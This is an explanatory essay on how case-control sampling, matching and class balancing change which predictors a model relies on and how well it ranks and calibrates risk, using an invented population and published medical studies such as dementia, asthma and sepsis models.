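# How the Sampling of Training and Evaluation Data Shapes Which Predictors a Model Relies On

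## Samples, populations and predictors

A predictive model estimates an outcome from inputs, such as whether a patient will develop cancer within two years or whether a request to a chatbot is an attempt at misuse. Developers usually gather examples with known outcomes, and a learning algorithm searches for the weights on the inputs that best reproduce those outcomes. What the model learns therefore depends partly on the world and partly on how the developers gathered the examples. Two teams can start from the same hospital records, draw their examples differently and end up with models that rely on different inputs. One dementia model, for example, did not use age because the researchers had matched people with dementia to others of the same age.

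*Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes* (Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of sampling health records to predict early-onset gastrointestinal cancer. Two designs followed whole groups of patients, of whom between 0.12% and 0.17% developed the cancer within two years. The other five included ten patients without the cancer for each patient with it, which raised the share to about 9%. Three learning algorithms ranked the inputs more similarly when trained on the whole groups. With the ten-to-one samples, the ranking depended more on the algorithm and on the date from which the researchers looked back. On patients from a later period, one algorithm identified the rare cancers best when trained on a whole group, and the other two when trained on a ten-to-one sample.

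A *predictor* is any input, or pattern in the input, that a model can use to guess the outcome; machine-learning papers usually call it a "feature". A *case* is an example, such as a patient or a chat message, that has the outcome of interest, and a *control* is an example without it. The *base rate* is the share of cases in a population or sample.

### An invented population

The effects of sampling are easiest to follow in a population simple enough to check by hand. The fictional population below has 424 cases and 100,000 controls, a base rate of 0.42%. The only two predictors are whether a person is old or young and whether they have a certain symptom.

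| Group | Cases | Controls | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no symptom | 72 | 72,000 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Young, symptom | 32 | 8,000 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| Old, no symptom | 160 | 16,000 | 0.010 | −4.61 |
| Old, symptom | 160 | 4,000 | 0.040 | −3.22 |

The *odds* in a group are the number of cases divided by the number of controls, while a probability divides the cases by everyone in the group. The two are close when the outcome is rare. For old people with the symptom, the odds are 0.040 and the probability is 160 in 4,160, or 0.038. Old age multiplies the odds by 10, from 0.001 to 0.010 among people without the symptom and from 0.004 to 0.040 among people with it. The symptom multiplies the odds by 4 at either age. Statisticians call these multipliers odds ratios.

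Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the natural logarithm of the odds, because there multiplication becomes addition. A logistic regression that learns from the whole table arrives at

log-odds = −6.91 + 2.30 × old + 1.39 × symptom

where "old" and "symptom" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The numbers 2.30 and 1.39 are the *coefficients*, and they are simply the logarithms of 10 and 4. The −6.91 is the intercept, the log-odds of a young person without the symptom. For an old person with the symptom the sum comes to −3.22, and raising *e* to that power gives back odds of 0.04. The formula reproduces the table exactly only because the numbers make each predictor's effect the same at every level of the other. Real data are never so tidy.

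The usual measure of how well a model separates cases from controls is the *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random case above a random control, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this model, a case who is old and has the symptom scores above 96% of the controls and ties with the other 4%, which gives a probability of 98%. The corresponding figures are 88% for an old case without the symptom, 76% for a young case with it, and 36% for a young case without it. Weighting these figures by each group's share of all cases (38%, 38%, 8% and 17%) gives an AUC of 0.82. No model with only these two predictors could do better on this population. Age alone would reach 0.78, and the symptom alone 0.67.

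AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so it depends on the size of the scores. This model gives an old person with the symptom a risk of 3.8%, and 3.8% of such people are cases, so its predictions are calibrated as well as accurately ranked. A model can easily have one of these properties without the other.

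### Association and reliance

Among the 424 cases, 192 have the symptom, compared with 12,000 of the 100,000 controls, which gives an odds ratio of about 6.1 when age is ignored. This is more than 4 because old people have the symptom more often, so the odds ratio includes some of the effect of age.

The factor of 6.1 is an *association*, a property of the data that exists before anyone trains a model. *Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when one predictor changes and the others stay fixed. With the same association in the data, the model above relies on the symptom by a factor of 4, a model without access to age would rely on it by a factor of 6.1, and a model that used only age would not rely on it at all.

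Published rankings of "important" predictors often measure how strongly each predictor is associated with the outcome. Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, trained the same kind of neural network on two differently drawn samples of people with mild asthma. They ranked each predictor by the AUC of a model that used only that predictor. These AUCs ran from 0.50 to 0.63 in the sample with the natural base rate and from 0.50 to 0.72 in the sample with extra cases, and the top predictors largely overlapped. So the two samples contained much the same associations, at least near the top of the list. One-predictor models cannot show whether the two full networks, with every predictor available at once, relied on those predictors in the same way.

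Another measure of reliance, from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, is a trained model's error after one predictor is scrambled across the examples, divided by its error before. Scrambling removes the predictor's information about the outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the predictor, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubled. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a predictor as evidence for the outcome although it is actually evidence against it. In the invented population, scrambling age cuts the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.61, while scrambling the symptom cuts it only to 0.78.

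Here age matters more by both the scrambling test and the coefficients, but the two measures can differ. A predictor present in one person in a million can have an enormous coefficient, yet scrambling it would hardly change the total error. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes the related point that in linear models the scrambling measure reflects correlations among predictors, which the coefficients do not account for. Below, "reliance" keeps its narrower meaning of a change in output, which in a logistic regression is the coefficient, and "scrambling" refers to the test of error.

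Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data while relying on quite different predictors. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. The data therefore do not fully determine how a model weights its predictors, and a developer who chooses between two similarly accurate models may also be choosing, without noticing, which predictors to rely on.

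A model's reliance on a predictor is fragile when the predictor is a shortcut or a proxy. A *shortcut* works in the sample because of how the sample was made, and fails in use. A *proxy* works only because it tracks something else. If a doctor orders a scan because she already suspects a tumour, the order predicts the tumour only because it tracks her suspicion. Redrawing the sample can remove a shortcut but will usually leave a proxy in place, since doctors order scans on suspicion in the wider population too.

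### Ways of drawing a sample

*Full-population data* have the same proportion and variety of cases and controls as the setting where the model will be used. Medical researchers usually get them from a cohort, by taking everyone who meets some criterion, such as a clinic visit, and following them to see who falls ill. The date of the visit then serves as the *index date*, when the model is treated as making its prediction, and every predictor must come from before it. A random subset of the cohort still counts as full-population data. A *curated sample* is one in which somebody chose which cases and controls to include.

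Cost is a common reason to curate a sample. *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026) describes how a health system may hold routine records on everyone but laboratory, genomic or expert-read imaging data on only a few. If cases are rare, it makes sense to spend the budget on them. This produces a *case-control sample*, which includes most or all of the cases and only a fraction of the controls.

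In the simplest version, the researchers keep only a random sample of the controls. From the invented population, they might keep all 424 cases and 1,000 controls, which raises the base rate from 0.42% to about 30%. The share of controls they keep, here 1%, is the *control sampling fraction*.

Even random subsampling takes some care when people enter and leave a study at different times. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, describe the usual procedure, in which researchers randomly draw one or more controls for each case from everyone who was still under observation and free of the disease when that case fell ill. People who stay in the study longer are eligible for more of these draws. In the paper's worked example, men tend to leave early, so women make up 75% of the sampled controls but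 only 50% of all controls, even though the sampling did not select by sex.

In a *matched sample*, researchers choose controls that resemble the cases on named variables. In the invented population, matching one control to each case by age means taking 104 of the 80,000 young controls and 320 of the 20,000 old ones. The control sampling fraction is then 0.13% among the young and 1.6% among the old, and three quarters of both cases and controls are old. *Methotrexate and relative risk of dementia amongst patients with rheumatoid arthritis* matched up to 25 controls to each person with dementia by gender, general practice and age to within two years. Each control's index date was the date its case was diagnosed.

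The researchers in that study wanted to measure the relation between one drug and dementia, which differences in age could obscure. According to *A Rigorous Machine Learning Analysis Pipeline for Biomedical Binary Classification* (2020), epidemiologists use matching to reduce confounding, in which a third factor drives both the exposure and the disease. For someone who wants to predict dementia, however, age is useful information.

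The most extreme form of matching is the *contrast pair*, two examples that differ as little as possible but have opposite labels. For a classifier of film reviews, "the plot is gripping" and "the plot is hardly gripping" could form such a pair. People who build text datasets often write these pairs deliberately or edit an existing example until its label flips, whereas a hospital database contains only the nearly identical cases that happened to be recorded.

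Sometimes cases and controls come from different places. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, audited a public collection of voice recordings in which all 62 Canadians in the Parkinson comparison had the disease. Anything that reveals the country, even the microphone, could in principle serve as a shortcut. The groups also differed in age, and a model given only age separated them about as well as a neural network that processed the recordings. Cases and controls can also differ in less visible ways within a single study. The pancreatic cancer data in *A Rigorous Machine Learning Analysis Pipeline for Biomedical Binary Classification* included 800 cases. The controls were the 4,298 healthy participants, out of more than 100,000, for whom genetic data already existed, and 85% of them were men.

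A scheme in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024), which follows earlier work by Zadrozny, helps to sort these designs by what an example's chance of entering the sample depends on. It may depend on nothing, on the predictors alone, on the outcome alone, or on both. Simple random thinning depends on the outcome alone. Matching, contrast pairs and separate sources for cases and controls depend on both, and this kind of selection can change the relation between a predictor and the outcome. Chauhan and colleagues concentrate on selection by predictors alone, which they consider the most important kind in practice. That may be right for patients who drop out of studies, but deliberately curated data mostly fall into the other categories.

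### What the sample is for

Developers can use the same sample to set a model's weights, to choose between models, or only to report a score without acting on it. A sample used to set the weights is a training sample. To choose a model, developers fit several versions, or save one version at many stages of training, then score them all on held-out examples and keep the best. An *evaluation sample* is any data that developers use to score, tune or choose a model, as distinct from the data that set its weights.

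European law makes nearly the same distinctions. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the EU AI Act, developers use training data to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings and learning process, and testing data for an independent check before the system goes on the market. For high-risk systems, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, all three must be relevant, representative and free of errors. A case-control sample is unrepresentative by design, at least in its base rate, so a developer who uses one would presumably have to justify it.

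A flaw in a sample has different consequences depending on the sample's role. In a training sample, it changes the model's weights. In a sample used to choose between candidate models, it changes which model reaches users but not any candidate's weights. In a sample used only for scoring, it misleads people about the model without changing it. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues demonstrated this last effect with an existing breast cancer model. On a full cohort from Rotterdam, the model's C-index, a measure related to the AUC for time-to-event outcomes, was 0.65. On unmatched case-control samples from the same cohort, it was 0.61, and correcting for the sampling brought it back to 0.65.

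In practice the roles overlap. Shukla and colleagues stopped training their voice model when its results on a held-out part of the data no longer improved, then reported the score from that same part, which, as they acknowledge, biases the score. People can also use a reported score to select a model once they compare it with another score. The asthma networks of Xie and colleagues had an AUC of 0.85 with the case-control design and 0.70 with the cohort design, but the researchers tested the two on differently sampled data. A developer who kept the first network because of its higher AUC would be choosing between models without having compared them on the same patients.

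## Over-representing the rare outcome: what changes and what does not

Training on a case-control sample that keeps only a random subset of the controls inflates every predicted risk, but it does not necessarily change how the model weights its predictors. For logistic regression, the conditions under which the weights stay the same can be stated exactly.

### A constant shift in the log-odds

Let f₁ be the fraction of cases that enters the sample and f₀ the control sampling fraction. Consider all the people who share some set of predictor values, x. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a sampled person from this group is a case or a control:

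P(case | x, sampled) = f₁ × P(case | x) / P(sampled | x)

P(control | x, sampled) = f₀ × P(control | x) / P(sampled | x)

The ratio of these two probabilities is the odds, and P(sampled | x) cancels:

odds in the sample = (f₁ / f₀) × odds in the population

log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the population + ln(f₁ / f₀)

The added term does not contain x, so it is the same for everyone. If a logistic formula describes the population correctly, the same formula with a different intercept describes the sample correctly. Lee, Scott and Wild, in *On the Breslow-Holubkov estimator*, credit Anderson (1972) with the result for predictors that take a limited set of values and Prentice and Pyke (1979) with the general version. Those papers also showed that researchers can run ordinary logistic regression on a case-control sample, as if they had followed a whole cohort, and get valid coefficients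 and standard errors for everything except the intercept.

In the invented population, keeping all 424 cases and 1% of the controls gives, on average, this sample:

| Group | Cases | Controls | Odds in sample | Risk learned from sample | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no symptom | 72 | 720 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.10% |
| Young, symptom | 32 | 80 | 0.4 | 29% | 0.40% |
| Old, no symptom | 160 | 160 | 1 | 50% | 0.99% |
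| Old, symptom | 160 | 40 | 4 | 80% | 3.8% |

Old age still multiplies the odds by 10 and the symptom still multiplies them by 4. A logistic regression trained on this sample arrives at

log-odds = −2.30 + 2.30 × old + 1.39 × symptom

which is the population formula with ln 100, or 4.61, added to the intercept. The AUC is still 0.82, because thinning removes the same share of controls at every score. Randomly thinning the test patients therefore cannot raise a model's AUC, and the AUC gap between Xie and colleagues' two asthma networks must come from something else in their designs.

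The coefficients become less certain in the sample. The standard error of the symptom's coefficient rises from 0.10 in the full population to 0.16, a modest increase given that the sample leaves out 99,000 people.

### Risk scores and precision

The model trained on the sample gives an old person with the symptom an 80% risk, when the true risk is 3.8%. Suppose a clinic recalls everyone whose score exceeds 50%, which means old people with the symptom. This group contains 38% of all cases and 4% of all controls, both in the sample and in the population. But *precision*, the share of recalled people who are cases, falls from 80% (160 out of 200) in the sample to 3.8% (160 out of 4,160) in the population, where the clinic recalls 25 healthy people for each one with the disease.

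The odds that a flagged person is a case equal the pre-test odds of the outcome multiplied by the share of cases flagged divided by the share of controls flagged. Sampling on the outcome changes only the pre-test odds.

In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise malignant lung nodules, using 357 malignant and 322 benign ones. It misclassified about a quarter of each kind. On data with that mix, roughly 77% of the nodules it classified as malignant would be malignant. If only one nodule in a hundred were malignant, as might happen in screening, that share would fall to about 3%, and nearly one person in four would need further examination.

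### Correcting the intercept or weighting the sample

Two standard corrections for over-representing the rare outcome need only its base rate in the population. King and Zeng (2001) describe both in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, written for political scientists who study wars. Their data contained 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which were at war. They advised researchers to collect all the wars and a small random share of the peaceful pairs, then correct for this sampling.

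*Prior correction* leaves the coefficients alone and adjusts the intercept. If τ is the base rate in the population and ȳ is the share of cases in the sample, then

corrected intercept = sample intercept − ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

In the example, (1 − τ)/τ is 100,000/424 and ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 424/1,000. Their product is 100, so the correction subtracts ln(100) ≈ 4.61 from the estimated intercept and restores it to −6.91.

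*Inverse-probability weighting* changes the training instead. It weights each case by τ/ȳ and each control by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), which here are 0.014 and 1.42. A control therefore counts 100 times as much as a case, and the weighted sample has the same proportions of cases and controls as the full population.

Both methods recover the original formula in this example, but weighting is noisier because a few heavily weighted controls represent everyone else. *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies* (Scott, 2006) describes a study of about 250 Auckland children with meningitis and a similar number without it. The weighted estimates were about 50% efficient, so they would need roughly twice as many children to be as precise as the unweighted ones. The argument for weighting depends on what happens when the model is wrong.

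### When the model has the wrong shape

The slopes stay fixed only if the model's formula can express the true log-odds. When it cannot, training converges on what Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls the "least false" coefficients. These minimise the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over the people in the sample, so they change when the mix of people changes. Hjort points out that two laboratories could study the same phenomenon, sample it differently and publish estimates of two different quantities.

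Suppose that in the invented population the symptom still multiplies a young person's odds by 4 but no longer changes an old person's odds, so that old people with the symptom include 40 cases instead of 160. The developer fits the same formula as before, with one coefficient for age and one for the symptom, so the symptom's coefficient is a compromise between the two age groups. A model trained on the full population multiplies the odds by 1.58 when the symptom is present. A model trained on all the cases and 1% of the controls multiplies them by 2.00. The symptom's coefficient rises by half, from 0.46 to 0.69, although nobody selected anyone by age or symptom.

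This happens because thinning removes more information about the old than about the young. Only 40 of the remaining controls are old and have the symptom, and the comparison among the old loses about half its statistical weight. The comparison among the young, where controls still outnumber cases, loses about a quarter, so the compromise moves towards the young. If the developer added a third coefficient for being old and having the symptom, both samples would give the right answers of 4 and 1.

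Leaving out a predictor does not always cause this. In a model that uses only the symptom, having the symptom multiplies the odds by 6.1 in both the original population and the thinned sample, because a model with a single yes-or-no predictor cannot get the shape of the relationship wrong.

Scott reports a similar calculation for a continuous predictor and an outcome that affects 1 person in 400. The true log-odds followed a gentle curve, but the fitted model was a straight line. When the curve flattened at higher values, the fitted slope was 1.89 with population weights and 2.61 with cases and controls weighted equally, as in an unweighted sample with equal numbers of each. When the curve steepened, the slopes were 3.25 and 2.77. So over-representing cases can increase or decrease a predictor's fitted slope, depending on whether the true curve flattens or steepens. With 200 cases and 200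 controls, a standard test would have detected the curvature only about half the time.

In both of Scott's examples, the straight line matches the true slope at some point between the average control and the average case. Population weights put that point among higher-risk people, and equal weights put it nearer the average person. The better choice depends on who the model is for. A developer who mostly needs to distinguish high-risk people from very-high-risk people has reason to prefer population weights.

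King and Zeng recommend weighting in most situations where the base rate is known, partly because wrong models are so common in social science. Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, conclude that the usual belief in the greater robustness of weighting is not always justified. The flattening curve supports their conclusion, at least for small samples. With 200 cases and 200 controls, the weighted estimates were so noisy that they fell further from the population slope, on average, than the unweighted ones, even though only weighting was meant to estimate that slope. Capping the weights at 10 to 1 recovered most of the lost efficiency. Scott's practical advice is to fit the model with and without weights, since a clear difference between the coefficients is evidence that the formula is wrong. The comparison takes little extra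 work and shows a developer whether the sampling has affected the coefficients.

### Penalties, trees and neural networks

Many developers depart from plain logistic regression by adding a penalty on large coefficients to keep the model from fitting noise. The penalty shrinks coefficients more when the data contain less evidence, and thinning the controls removes evidence. In the original invented population, a penalty that shrinks the symptom's coefficient by a sixth would shrink it by roughly a third after 99% of the controls are removed. Coefficients backed by less evidence shrink more, so the predictors' relative weights can change too. Duplicating the cases has the opposite effect, because the copies count as new evidence. Retuning the penalty after resampling offsets some of these effects.

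Decision trees have no intercept to absorb the shift. A tree divides people by one predictor at a time, and many algorithms choose the split that most reduces *Gini impurity*, the chance that two people drawn at random from a group have different outcomes. Suppose the invented population also has a rare sign, present in 40 cases and 100 controls. Splitting the full population on the sign reduces impurity by 0.00022 and splitting on age by 0.00007, so the tree starts with the sign. After thinning, about one control with the sign remains, and the reductions are 0.027 for the sign and 0.116 for age, so the tree starts with age. The order in which a tree uses its predictors therefore depends on the base rate, although the tree may still use the sign further down, and the difference would be less distinct in an ensemble of hundreds of trees.

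A neural network that outputs a probability usually has an intercept in its last layer. If the network is flexible enough to represent the true log-odds and has enough data, its best solution on the thinned sample is the population solution plus the same constant. Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that adjusting the decision threshold afterwards is still the wrong fix, because a network trained on the wrong base rate is likely to learn wrong associations. They propose a training loss that takes the base rate into account. Given the constant-shift result, their argument applies only to networks that are too rigid, heavily penalised or short of data. This may include many networks in medicine, where datasets of a few hundred examples are common.

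### Balancing the classes

Machine-learning practitioners often resample their data until it has as many cases as controls, which is called class balancing. They began doing this because a model can ignore a rare class and still be right nearly all the time. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while calling every example negative would have been 97.68% accurate.

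Random undersampling discards controls, as in the example above. Random oversampling duplicates cases. SMOTE, introduced in 2002, creates synthetic cases. It takes a real case, picks one of the five cases most similar to it, and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two. More than 34,000 works cite the SMOTE paper.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods with logistic regression, both plain and penalised. One test used 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 whatever the method. Balancing made the models overestimate the log-odds of cancer by 1.32 to 1.50, and the constant-shift formula gives 1.44 for that training set. The main harm in the paper's title is therefore the intercept shift,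 and in the simulations, re-estimating the intercept on the original data nearly always removed it.

Balancing the data also did not help detect cancers that the ordinary model could not. At a 50% threshold, the ordinary model caught about 30% of malignant tumours. Either lowering its threshold to the base rate or balancing the data and keeping the 50% threshold raised this to between 69% and 75%, with a similar increase in false alarms.

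Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other kinds of model in *Tipping the Balance*, retraining published models on ten clinical datasets covering about 606,000 patients. The typical change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. For four of their models, the table compares the shift that the formula gives for full balancing with the overestimate of the log-odds that they measured. XGBoost, in the third row, is a popular gradient-boosting program that combines many decision trees.

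| Task and model | Base rate | Shift from formula | Undersampling | Duplicated cases | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 3.18 | 3.42 | 3.27 | 1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | 3.03 | 3.16 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

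Undersampling shifts the predictions of all four models, including the neural network and the trees, by about the expected constant, but not in every task. For weekly low blood sugar, XGBoost overestimated by about 1.0, while the formula gives 2.2. In two other tasks, the models were badly miscalibrated before any balancing.

After duplication or SMOTE, the more flexible models depart from the formula. With duplication, a plausible reason is that an ensemble of trees can isolate the repeated patients, so new patients do not get the raised score. SMOTE changes the predictor values among the cases as well as the share of cases. Consistent with this, Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the analytic correction for a changed base rate worked for tree ensembles after undersampling but not after SMOTE.

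Liu nevertheless regards undersampling as the greater danger. On a dataset with 70 controls per case, it raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training sets that undersampling leaves. But adding ln 70 to the log-odds turns a risk of 1.4% into 50% however large the sample, so that constant probably explains much of the increase. Small samples also cause harm. In one of Andersen and colleagues' tasks, which had fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, undersampling cut the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.65.

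Findings differ on whether recalibration can repair the damage. Liu reports that one recalibration step after training eliminates it with almost no loss of AUC. Andersen and colleagues report that in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), standard recalibration did not fully correct the models. Both results are possible, because recalibration easily removes a constant shift in the predictions but cannot restore a ranking that synthetic or repeated cases have distorted.

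Published applications may also overstate how well balancing works. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 300 uses of SMOTE that 37% resampled the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. A synthetic case in the test set can then lie on a line between two real cases in the training set, which makes it unusually easy to recognise.

Because these experiments measured ranking and calibration rather than reliance, the evidence that balancing the classes does not change reliance is mostly mathematical. It covers random undersampling of a correctly specified model. The same mathematics means that balancing the classes cannot remove a shortcut. In the Parkinson's recordings that Shukla and colleagues audited, if speakers were discarded at random until the classes were equal in size, every Canadian speaker would still be a case. Weakening such a shortcut requires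 balancing the groups within each class instead.

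## Matching: how a strong predictor loses its weight

When researchers match controls to cases by country, each country supplies the same share of the cases as of the controls. With the Parkinson's recordings, this would have meant recruiting healthy Canadians. After matching, neither the country nor anything that merely reveals it, such as the microphone, can separate the two classes. But matching does this to any matched variable, whether its link to the outcome is an accident of data collection or a fact about the disease. Medical researchers usually match on age, so age cannot separate the classes in their data, even though it is one of the best predictors of many diseases.

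### The invented population, matched by age

Suppose researchers match five controls by age to each of the 424 cases in the invented population. They select 520 of the 80,000 young controls for the 104 young cases, and 1,600 of the 20,000 old controls for the 320 old cases. They don't select controls by symptom, so within each age group the symptom stays as common as it was in the population, at 10% of the young controls and 20% of the old ones.

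| Group | Cases | Controls | Odds in sample | Odds in population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no symptom | 72 | 468 | 0.154 | 0.001 |
| Young, symptom | 32 | 52 | 0.615 | 0.004 |
| Old, no symptom | 160 | 1,280 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Old, symptom | 160 | 320 | 0.500 | 0.040 |

The symptom still multiplies the odds by 4 at either age. Old age, which multiplied the odds by 10 in the population, now multiplies them by 0.81. A logistic regression trained on this sample arrives at

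log-odds = −1.87 − 0.21 × old + 1.39 × symptom

so old age now looks slightly protective.

After matching, a model with age as its only predictor would give old age a factor of exactly 1, because both age groups have five controls per case. A model that also includes the symptom would give old age a factor below 1. Old people have the symptom more often, and the symptom raises the odds, so the two age groups can have the same overall odds only if an old person has lower odds than a young person with the same symptom status.

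The size of the reversal depends on how much of age's overall effect comes through the other predictors. In the population, old age multiplies the odds of disease by 10 with the symptom held fixed and by 12.3 with it ignored, because the second figure includes some of the symptom's effect. Matching divides age's odds ratio by 12.3, however many controls there are per case, which leaves 10 / 12.3, or 0.81. If the symptom were equally common at every age, the two odds ratios would almost agree and matching would leave age with an odds ratio near 1. In a model with many predictors that track age, such as a long list of chronic illnesses, age's odds ratio with the others held fixed could be much smaller than its overall one, which would make the reversal larger.

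The age coefficient of −0.21 is small, but it is enough to make the model rank a young person above an old person when both have the symptom or both lack it, although the old person's true odds are ten times higher. The model's AUC is 0.65 in the matched sample and 0.53 in the population, barely better than chance. Deleting the age term would raise the population AUC to 0.67, and the model trained on everyone reaches 0.82.

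### Restoring the age effect

The damage is reversible if the developer knows how the matching was done. The constant shift from the previous section applies separately within each age group. Matching keeps all the cases, and the control sampling fraction f₀ now depends on age:

log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the population − ln f₀(age)

For the young, f₀ is 520 / 80,000, or 0.65%. For the old, it is 1,600 / 20,000, or 8%. The age coefficient therefore shifts by the logarithm of the young fraction over the old one:

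age coefficient in the sample = age coefficient in the population + ln( f₀(young) / f₀(old) )

−0.21 = 2.30 + ln(0.0065 / 0.08) = 2.30 − 2.51

To reverse this, the developer adds ln f₀(age) to each person's predicted log-odds. Statisticians call a term that is fixed in advance instead of estimated an *offset*. Here the offset is −5.04 for the young and −2.53 for the old. For an old person with the symptom, the sum is −1.87 − 0.21 + 1.39 − 2.53 = −3.22, the same as in the population. Old age again multiplies the odds by 10, and the AUC is again 0.82. The offset also corrects the intercept, so the predicted risks are calibrated.

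Alternatively, the developer can weight each control by 1 / f₀ during training, so that a young control counts 154 times and an old one 12.5 times. *Case–control matching* (Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland, 2017) describes this weighting as a way to "undo" the matching, but warns that the necessary data are often unreliable or unavailable, because the matched sample does not show how many potential controls of each age there were. A developer with a hospital database may be able to count them. Researchers who matched on age, sex and medical practice together would need a fraction for every combination, and many combinations would contain only a few people.

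Because the offset depends only on age, matching preserves any difference in the symptom's effect between young and old people. Mansournia and colleagues make the same point about matched studies in general, but note that tests for such differences have little statistical power.

Matching within age bands removes only part of the relation between age and disease. Suppose researchers match within five-year bands for a disease whose risk climbs steadily with age. Every band then has the same ratio of controls to cases, so risk in the sample no longer climbs from one band to the next. Within each band, however, the cases still tend to be older than the controls. Risk in the sample therefore rises across each band and drops back at the next boundary, a pattern that Mansournia and colleagues call a saw-tooth. A model with a single straight-line term for age cannot fit this pattern, so they recommend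 a separate term for each band, plus one for a person's distance from the middle of the band. A flexible model given exact ages could learn the saw-tooth without these terms, and would then rely on a pattern that exists only in the sample.

### A dementia model without age

In 2021, researchers used a US insurance-claims database to rebuild two published case-control models, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes, and trained a cohort version of each. All four were logistic regressions with a penalty that can set weak coefficients to zero. The researchers then tested the models on later patients, predicting, as a clinic might, each person's risk over the three years after an ordinary doctor's visit.

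The dementia model used controls matched to cases on age, sex and visit date, which gave 11,016 cases and 35,393 controls. The diabetes model used controls matched on location and on when people joined the insurance plan. There were 12.3 million later patients for dementia and 8.9 million for diabetes.

| Model | AUC on its own held-out data | AUC on later patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk |
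|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, matched on age and sex | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, cohort | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, not matched on age | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes, cohort | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Age dropped out of the matched dementia model but stayed in the cohort model. The matched model's mean prediction of 23.95% is close to the share of cases in its training sample, so correcting the intercept would have fixed most of the overestimate, but it would not have changed the AUC.

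The researchers attributed the gap in AUC to the missing age variable. This probably explains most of it, but the cohort model also ranked patients better within each five-year age group, where age matters little. The matched model could use only records from at least two years before the diagnosis, while the cohort model could use records up to the day of the visit. This may explain some of the remaining difference.

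The diabetes model, by contrast, ranked the same later patients about as well as the cohort model did. Its training sample also over-represented cases, at 9%, but age remained available as a predictor. The two replications therefore agree with the invented example, in which over-representing cases did not change the AUC but matching on a strong predictor sharply lowered it. Two models from one database are limited evidence, and the researchers point out that published models may be the ones for which a case-control design causes fewer problems.

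### Sepsis and a suspicious result

*Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability for Machine Learning-Based Sepsis Prediction in ICUs*, a 2026 preprint, studies how to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. It compares full training sets with matched and randomly undersampled ones. The data come from a Swiss hospital (29,698 stays), a Boston hospital (63,425) and a group of 208 American hospitals (123,413), according to the 2025 version, *Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability for AI-driven Sepsis Prediction in ICUs*. The researchers varied the number of controls per case from ten down to two and tested every model on unmatched patients.

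Depending on the cohort, 35 to 43 clinical measurements differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis in the full training sets, but only 24 to 29 did in the most strongly matched sets. A smaller sample alone can make differences lose significance, but random undersampling to the same ratios preserved most of them. In the Swiss cohort, which was the smallest, many differences also lost significance under random undersampling to two controls per case.

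The loss came largely from when researchers observed the controls, rather than from matching on age and sex. Aligning controls with cases by time since admission, without matching on demographics, had a comparable effect. The significance tests examined one measurement at a time, so they show that associations in the data weakened but are less informative about how a model with all the measurements would weight them.

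The preprint's results for trained models are harder to accept. The researchers measured performance partly by the *area under the precision-recall curve*, roughly a model's average precision as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. A useless model scores the base rate, which was about 0.02 in the Swiss test set. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.06 there after training on the full data and 0.95 after training on a set undersampled to ten controls per case. The undersampling discarded only about a third of the controls.

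The balancing experiments showed that discarding controls should not have this effect, and the figure for logistic regression on the same data rose only from 0.055 to 0.057. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) reported that undersampling the negatives made another sepsis model's test performance much worse.

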